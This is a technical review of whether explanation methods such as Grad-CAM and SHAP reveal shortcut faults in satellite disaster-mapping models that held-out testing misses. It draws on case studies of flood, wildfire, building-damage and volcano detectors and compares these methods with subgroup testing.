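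These experiments used everyday photographs. A developer of a fire detector could run the same test by training two models, one on a set with stripes added to most of the fire images and the other on a set with stripes added to an equal share of fire and non-fire images. If the explanations look the same for both models, they can't be used to detect reliance on the stripes. Stripes and blank corners stand out at least as much as a watermark, so Clark and colleagues' results are a serious concern for satellite images.

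### Explanations that look right

Experts often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. This can be misleading, because they usually know whether the model's map is right before they interpret the heatmap. Banerjee and Daou made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two flood models they compared, a transformer and a U-Net. In one scene, the transformer responded strongly along a river and the U-Net responded faintly. They took the strong response as a sign that the transformer had recognised the flood, and the faint one as the reason for the U-Net's poor map. In another scene, they blamed the transformer's strong response for mapping too much water and credited the U-Net's faint response with a more accurate map. Either interpretation may be correct, but nobody could have used the heatmaps to predict which model would do better.

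Lee and Li used a score instead of this kind of judgement. They trained five types of network, ten times each, to map water from radar, visible light and near-infrared images. They then measured how often radar contributed most when a network correctly mapped a water pixel under cloud.

The networks were almost equally accurate, with IoU between 83.6% and 85.7%, but the share of pixels for which radar contributed most ranged from 54.7% to 90.9%. That share also varied widely between training runs of the same network. For SegFormer, its standard deviation over ten runs was 24 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for IoU. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same test score may therefore have a model that relies on different input data.

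In some copies of the model, visible light contributed most under thick cloud, where it can't show the ground. Lee and Li suggest that these copies may have learned that thick cloud and floods often occur together. That would be dangerous, because they might report floods under any heavy cloud. Running them on cloudy scenes without a flood would show whether they do this, but Lee and Li do not report such a test.

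Their score covers only pixels that the model mapped correctly, so it doesn't explain errors. On a second dataset, they checked whether models used radar brightness to map floods on open land, as experts would. Near Nova Kakhovka in Ukraine, the score was above 99% for all three models tested, but their IoU was only 41% to 43%, which shows that a model can use the right data and still produce a poor map.

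### How people explain damage

Heatmaps also leave out much of what people say when they explain a judgement. In *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI*, Shin, Holstein and colleagues (2021) trained 60 crowdworkers to grade building damage and then gave each of them ten pairs of xBD images. One building in each pair was damaged, and the workers had to find it, grade the damage and explain their answer by drawing on the images and writing notes.

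Shin and colleagues identified six strategies in the answers:

- telling a causal story, such as a hurricane tearing off a roof
- comparing the images from before and after
- pointing to the damaged part of the building
- estimating how much of the building was damaged or whether it could be repaired
- giving reasons for doubt, such as a blurred image
- citing damage to other buildings or to the surrounding area

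Comparisons were common, with more than 200 references to a change in a particular building. A standard heatmap can highlight a damaged roof, but it can't show a cause, a comparison or uncertainty.

A heatmap is hard to judge when it highlights the water around a house instead of the house itself. The model may be using a shortcut, but some workers also relied on the surroundings, and xBD's flood grades depend partly on the surrounding water. An assessor would have to check whether the model still grades the house correctly when it is surrounded by water but undamaged.

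Shin and colleagues studied how people who were not disaster experts give explanations, and leave open whether explanations in these forms would improve responders' decisions. A model that produced fluent reasons like these might well be more persuasive, but the reasons would still need the same tests of faithfulness as a heatmap.

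## Have explanation methods caught failures that held-out tests missed?

No published case appears to show an explanation method exposing a fault in a wildfire, flood or damage map that held-out testing had missed and a later test confirmed. The closest satellite example is a detector of ground movement at volcanoes that also responded to salt lakes and unstable slopes, but its score on real images had already shown that it was failing. Experiments with everyday photographs show that explanation methods can find faults that held-out tests miss, but often fail to reveal those the user does not already suspect.

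### What would count as a catch

A convincing catch would meet four conditions:

1. The developers found the fault before anyone used the model in a disaster.
2. The held-out score had not shown it.
3. The explanation pointed to it.
4. A later test confirmed it, for example by removing the suspected feature from the images and measuring how the output changed.

If a model's held-out score already shows that it fails, an explanation may help to repair it but is not needed to show that the model is unsafe. A suspicious heatmap does not establish a failure until a test confirms that the model relies on the highlighted feature, because a heatmap can highlight a watermark that was useless to the model in training, as Clark and colleagues found.

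Researchers found several well-documented faults in disaster mapping without using explanation methods. A separate team's images of Tokyo revealed false alarms from the ACTIONS fire detector. Changes to the request showed that place names affect language models' responses. People found most of the known artifacts by looking at maps or plotting pixel values.

### What a systematic review found

Höhl and colleagues searched the Scopus, IEEE and Springer databases for papers from January 2017 to October 2023 that combined terms for remote sensing with terms for explainable or interpretable models. They had 964 papers after removing duplicates, kept 147 after reading them, and added 60 from their own libraries, for a total of 207.

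The most common reason for using explanations was "control", which includes assessing whether a model is trustworthy and looking for errors and biases. In practice, most of these studies compared how established models reach their answers. In one, researchers gave cloudy images to a land-cover network trained on cloud-free ones. Grad-CAM helped them work out the causes of its mistakes, such as cloud covering a structure or casting a shadow. They had introduced the cloud themselves, so they were diagnosing a failure they expected.

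Most studies supported their explanations with a few example images, sometimes cherry-picked. Only one study asked experts to judge explanations, and it had five experts on crop models. The few numerical tests hardly covered SHAP (a common way of estimating Shapley values) and related methods, although more than 90 papers used them.

Only 26 of the papers deal with natural hazards. Many of them predict where a landslide, flood or fire is likely from inputs such as slope, rainfall and vegetation, and use explanations to rank these risk factors. This can be good science, but it doesn't look for faults in a map of a disaster that has already happened. A few papers are closer to disaster mapping, including one on a flood detector whose output researchers could express as if-then rules, and one on a network that recognised fires and damaged buildings in aerial images. The clearest account of a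 fault among the hazard papers concerns the volcano detector.

Höhl and colleagues advise researchers to explain only models that already generalise well. This makes sense for a scientist who wants to learn about floods, because a poor model's explanations reveal little about the world. But it doesn't suit an assessor, who is still trying to find out whether the model will generalise.

Evidence from after October 2023 comes from a less systematic search for fire, flood and damage models explained with Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, and for satellite models with hidden shortcuts. That search could easily have missed a case. Developers may also have found shortcuts with a heatmap and fixed them without publishing anything.

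### Wildfire forecasts

Most recent studies that explain wildfire models concern forecasts of where fires will start or spread, not maps of ground already burning. Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Insight*, used SHAP to explain five types of model that forecast fires in the Mediterranean and California, partly to uncover potential biases. But they explained only fires that a model had predicted correctly, to keep the results consistent and reliable. This left out every miss and false alarm, so the explanations could not show whether the errors had a common cause.

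Vu and colleagues found a fault in the Mediterranean dataset by inspecting the data, and a count of missing values was enough to reveal it. About 31% of daytime and 36% of night-time land temperatures were missing, and the original software had filled the gaps with zeros. The temperatures are in kelvin, so a zero means −273 °C. When the researchers filled the gaps with average temperatures instead, spot checks on three neural networks showed higher accuracy.

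In *Comparative and Interpretative Analysis of CNN and Transformer Models*, Zhou, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared four neural networks that predict how a fire will spread by the next day. SHAP ranked the map of the existing fire second and third among 12 inputs in the two best networks, and last in the worst. They conclude that a model's reliance on this map is closely linked to its accuracy.

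That is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues interpreted the rankings after they knew the scores. Their interest in the fire map also came partly from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers removed inputs from the training data and found that removing the fire map did the most harm. SHAP ranked population density first for one of the two best networks. This might be worth checking as a possible shortcut, because populated areas may differ from empty ones in how fires are recorded as well as in how they spread.

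Becker, Natel and Nowack (2026), in *Assessing and explaining temporal deep learning models for wildfire danger prediction*, made a more direct check. They used published fire science to list how 19 inputs should affect fire danger. For example, hot air should raise it and moist soil should lower it. They then used SHAP to see whether each model had learned these relationships.

| Model | Average F1 | Expected relationships found (of 19) |
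|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.81 | 11 |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 12 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 13 |

XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, scored lower than the transformer but matched fire science slightly more often. The transformer may gain accuracy from shortcuts, but there are less worrying explanations. Several inputs are correlated, and SHAP can divide credit between them almost arbitrarily. An expected relationship may also be wrong for this task. No model learned the expected effect of wind speed, and Becker and colleagues suggest that the models may not separate hot, windy days from wet, windy ones. Finding out whether the mismatches matter would require testing the models in conditions where a shortcut and the real cause of fire would lead to different predictions.

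The researchers followed up one error, the transformer's failure to detect a large fire in the Spanish province of Zamora in June 2022. Lightning had reportedly started the fire. The transformer did detect another fire nearby in July. SHAP showed that moist soil lowered the predicted danger in June. The researchers then retrained the transformer without daytime land temperature, the most influential input on average across the models. The predicted probability of the June fire rose from 0.19 to 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.50.

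This is a good way to follow up an explanation, but the result is weak. It comes from a single fire, and retraining can change a borderline output for reasons unrelated to the missing input. The researchers call for tests on more fires. The miss was also visible in the held-out data before anyone calculated a SHAP value.

The two explanations of the June fire prediction can both be correct, even though the SHAP values had a negative total and the integrated gradients had a positive one. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, while integrated gradients compares it here with the output for an input of all zeros. The predicted probability of 0.19 can easily be below the first and above the second.

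### Leads in flood and damage mapping

The strongest lead in flood mapping is Lee and Li's finding that some copies of a network relied most on visible light under thick cloud, although they scored about as well as the others. This lead still needs to be confirmed with a test on cloudy scenes without a flood.

Two other possible cases began with errors that were visible without an explanation method. In one, Heydari and colleagues' detector mistook a roof window for a car. In the other, image searches returned pictures with matching blank corners.

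For building damage, the looser search found no case in which a heatmap led researchers to a confirmed shortcut. Models could plausibly use blue tarpaulins in Joplin or floodwater around a house as shortcuts.

### The volcano detector

*Detection of Volcanic Deformations in InSAR Velocity Maps* (Beker, Ansari and colleagues, 2022) gives the best satellite example of an explanation that helped to fix a model. InSAR compares radar signals from repeated satellite passes to measure ground movements as small as a few millimetres a year. Movement at a volcano can be an early sign of activity, so the team wanted a network that would flag volcanoes in the central Andes for experts to study.

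In *Fine-Tuning CNNs for Decreased Sensitivity to Non-Volcanic Deformation Velocity Signals*, Beker, Ansari and colleagues trained a network on 297,752 simulated images because very few real volcanoes were available, and kept the real images for testing. The network's ROC-AUC on the real images was 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Grad-CAM showed that the network was mistaking salt lakes and signals from slopes, which were both absent from the simulated images, for volcanic movement.

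The team then trained the last layers further on real images of the surrounding mountains, some with simulated volcanoes added. Training on 836 of these images raised the ROC-AUC to 86%, and a larger set that also included filtered and fully simulated images raised it to 88%. *Deep Learning for Subtle Volcanic Deformation Detection With InSAR Data* (Beker, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) reports that the improved model detected all the volcanic deformations in the test area, including one of only 5 millimetres a year.

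Testing on real images exposed the fault, because a ROC-AUC of 55% is an obvious failure. Grad-CAM helped to identify the cause, but it did not reveal a fault that testing had missed. If the team had tested only on simulated images, neither the score nor Grad-CAM could have shown the problem, because those images contained no salt lakes.

That help was probably useful, because each image covered a square 51 kilometres wide and could contain a volcano, a steep slope and a salt lake at once. A list of false alarms would show which images the network had misclassified, but not which part of each image had caused the error.

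The later scores only partly confirm the diagnosis. The team had removed images with large salt lakes in the middle from the new training data, and only several of the remaining images contained salt lakes. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence about slopes than about salt lakes. The team also used the same real test images to compare four training sets and four ways of training, so the best scores are probably slightly too high.

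The table compares the leads with the four conditions for a catch.

| Suspected fault | Found before use | Hidden by held-out score | Explanation pointed to it | Later test confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood network relies on visible light under cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car detector responds to a roof window | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Image search matches blank corners | Unclear | No | Only afterwards | Yes |
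| Fire forecast depends too much on land temperature | Yes | No | Partly | For one fire |
| Volcano detector responds to slopes and salt lakes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly for slopes |

### Watermarks on photographs of horses

Computer scientists call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' facial expressions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he could not see a face.

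The best-known example in machine learning comes from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs used for competitions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the lower left corner, heatmaps highlighted it, and the classifier failed when the researchers removed it.

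This case meets all four conditions, if a competition entry counts as a model that nobody has deployed. The test photographs had the same watermarks as the training photographs, so the shortcut raised the test score. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, in the extreme case, an explanation of a single test image can expose such a fault. A watermark is easy to spot because it sits in a corner and is unrelated to horses.

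The same classifier recognised boats by water and trains by rails. These shortcuts are harder to judge from a heatmap, because water really is evidence of a boat. A damage model that relies on rubble beside a building is hard to judge for the same reason.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* also describes a repeat of the experiment with another type of model, which learned from ordinary photographs and had to pick out horses as unusual. Its heatmaps again highlighted the watermark, along with bars, grids and fences. Fences may be a second shortcut, since many photographs of horses include them. The researchers ran this experiment because they already knew about the watermark, but the possible fence shortcut was new.

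The horse example is indirect evidence for disaster mapping. It shows that a heatmap can expose a small, distinct mark that training and test images share, such as a blank corner or a stripe. It provides little evidence that heatmaps can expose differences that affect a whole image.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a watermark can check whether a heatmap highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on planted artifacts and tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept-based methods, and rankings of the training examples that influenced an output. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which artifact to look for, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also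 sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

An earlier experiment reached much the same conclusion. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tested Grad-CAM and the concept-based method TCAV on models with known biases, and found that the methods could detect only very strong biases. Some unbiased models also produced explanations that looked biased. The paper points out that people expect a heatmap to highlight an object, so they would overlook a bias that affects the whole image, such as its quality, lighting or rotation.

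Many sensor changes are like this, such as a forgotten Sentinel-2 offset or a switch between radar brightness conventions. The heatmap could still highlight the river or the fire even though the model's threshold was wrong.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) describes a more demanding test. Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults, called trojans, each of which made a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appeared in the image. They tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained the triggers, but even with this help the methods often failed to identify the fault. An assessor of a fire detector would normally have no such images.

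Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that create images designed to activate a network strongly. These methods don't need the trigger to appear in existing data, so they could in principle reveal that a network responds to stripes even if no test image contains them. No published study seems to have used them to assess a disaster map.

The watermark experiments of 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. The more encouraging one pooled many heatmaps, which may be a better way to look for an unknown shortcut than reading heatmaps one at a time.

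Explanations can be useful despite false leads, provided that someone tests the leads. Suppose an assessor studies 40 features of the images, two of which are real shortcuts. The explanations flag both shortcuts and about a quarter of the 38 harmless features, giving her about 12 leads. If each takes an hour to test by editing some images, she finds two serious faults in a day and a half. If she reports all 12 as faults without testing them, the developers will waste time on ten that do not exist.

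### Scoring urban tiles separately

Subgroup testing, which scores different kinds of image separately, is the main alternative to explan ation methods for finding a hidden weakness. Suppose a fire detector is tested on 10,000 image tiles and misclassifies all 100 that show cities, but classifies 97% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy would be about 96%, and scoring the city tiles separately would reveal the failure.

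| Tiles | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other land | 9,900 | 9,603 | 97% |
| Cities | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,603 | 96% |

The fault lowers overall accuracy by only one point, to 96%, which would probably satisfy a developer, but it is obvious from the score for cities. Detecting it would take far fewer than 100 city tiles. If the detector were 97% accurate in cities, the chance of it failing on all of three independent tiles would be 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000.

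A saliency map can help only if a reviewer opens a city tile. About 1% of tiles show a city, so if she picks 50 at random, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. She also has to notice that the highlighted roof is not a fire. She would do better to look at the 397 tiles that the detector got wrong. A quarter of these are in cities, so ten random picks have about a 95% chance of including one, and she would see the pattern of towns without a heatmap.

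In the study of Mediterranean fire forecasts, Becker and colleagues mapped the transformer's predictions and noticed more errors inland. They then scored coastal and inland areas separately and found an F1 of 0.84 within 100 kilometres of the coast and 0.62 further inland. The overall F1 of about 0.81 did not show this difference. SHAP rankings averaged over all the test data would not have shown it either, because they describe which inputs matter, not where the predictions are wrong.

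Part of that gap may come from the measure, because F1, like precision, falls when fires are rarer. In the study, 73% of the fires were near the coast. Suppose there are 100 fires, split the same way, and 200 samples without fire, 120 of them inland. A model with a recall of 87% and a false alarm rate of 12.5% in both areas would have an F1 of about 0.87 near the coast and 0.72 inland. Researchers should report recall and the false alarm rate for each area to separate this effect from a real weakness.

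Other evidence suggests that the weakness was at least partly real. When the researchers trained a separate transformer for inland areas, F1 there rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Most explanation studies lack this kind of follow-up.

Subgroup testing can also miss failures, because somebody has to think of the right groups and the test set has to include enough images of each. It can also suggest weaknesses that aren't real. With six tiles for each of the 1,800 combinations of conditions in the ACTIONS requirements, a detector that was 97% accurate under all conditions would still get two or more tiles wrong in about 22 combinations by chance. A developer who searches through many groups has to confirm any apparent weakness on new images, as she would with one suggested by a heatmap.

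Explanation methods and held-out tests can work together. *ViG-Bias* (2024) uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to guide software that looks for biases, and reports that this improves several existing methods. It found that when a model had learned a shortcut, the heatmaps tended to focus on it. A disaster-mapping team could use such software to suggest groups of images to score separately, rather than relying entirely on its own guesses about where the model might fail.

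### When explanations have the advantage

Explanations are most likely to reveal a failure that held-out tests miss when the training and test images share the same shortcut. Suppose a team downloads every fire image from one data platform and every image without fire from another, and the first platform's software leaves a dark line, one pixel wide, along the edge of each image. A network trained on these images learns to predict fire from the line.

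A held-out test gives a perfect score, because the test images have the same lines. Keeping whole fires out of training makes no difference if the team prepared the images of every fire in the same way. Separate scores for cities, forests and farmland are perfect too. Once the model is in use, all new images come from the first platform and have the line, so the detector reports fire everywhere.

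A heatmap of almost any fire image might show the problem, because the bright area would follow the line at the edge instead of covering the fire. The team could confirm this without new labels by removing the line from 100 fire images, adding it to 100 images without fire, and running the network again. If most of the answers changed, the line would be the cause.

The team could also avoid the fault by preparing all its images in the same way, or find it by checking whether a simple program can guess the label from the edge pixels alone. Both methods work even if the heatmap doesn't reveal the fault, but someone has to think of them, and an explanation can provide the idea. If the platforms differed in overall brightness instead, the heatmap would have no line to highlight and might look normal.

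Some shortcuts stay harmless for years. If every new image of a fire had the line and no other image did, the detector would keep working until the platform changed its software. Explanations may be particularly useful for finding faults like this, because tests that count errors can't detect them until something changes.

The other promising situation is a new disaster with no labels. An analyst can make heatmaps for the new images straight away and check whether the model relies on cloud edges, shadows or other features unrelated to damage. But if she has an hour, labelling a random sample of buildings is usually a better use of it, because heatmaps don't give her an error rate. Once she has found some errors, heatmaps of the misclassified buildings might suggest a cause, such as thin cloud, and a remedy.

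Explanations might also help analysts choose which images to label. Höhl and colleagues describe a system by Kim and colleagues for classifying images on board a satellite. The system compares heatmaps from different parts of a network, and experts correct the highlighted areas in images where the network performs badly. The developers then retrain the network on the corrected images. In a disaster, this would be worth the extra work only if the selected images contained more errors than the same number of randomly chosen ones. Analysts would still need a separate random sample to estimate the map's accuracy.
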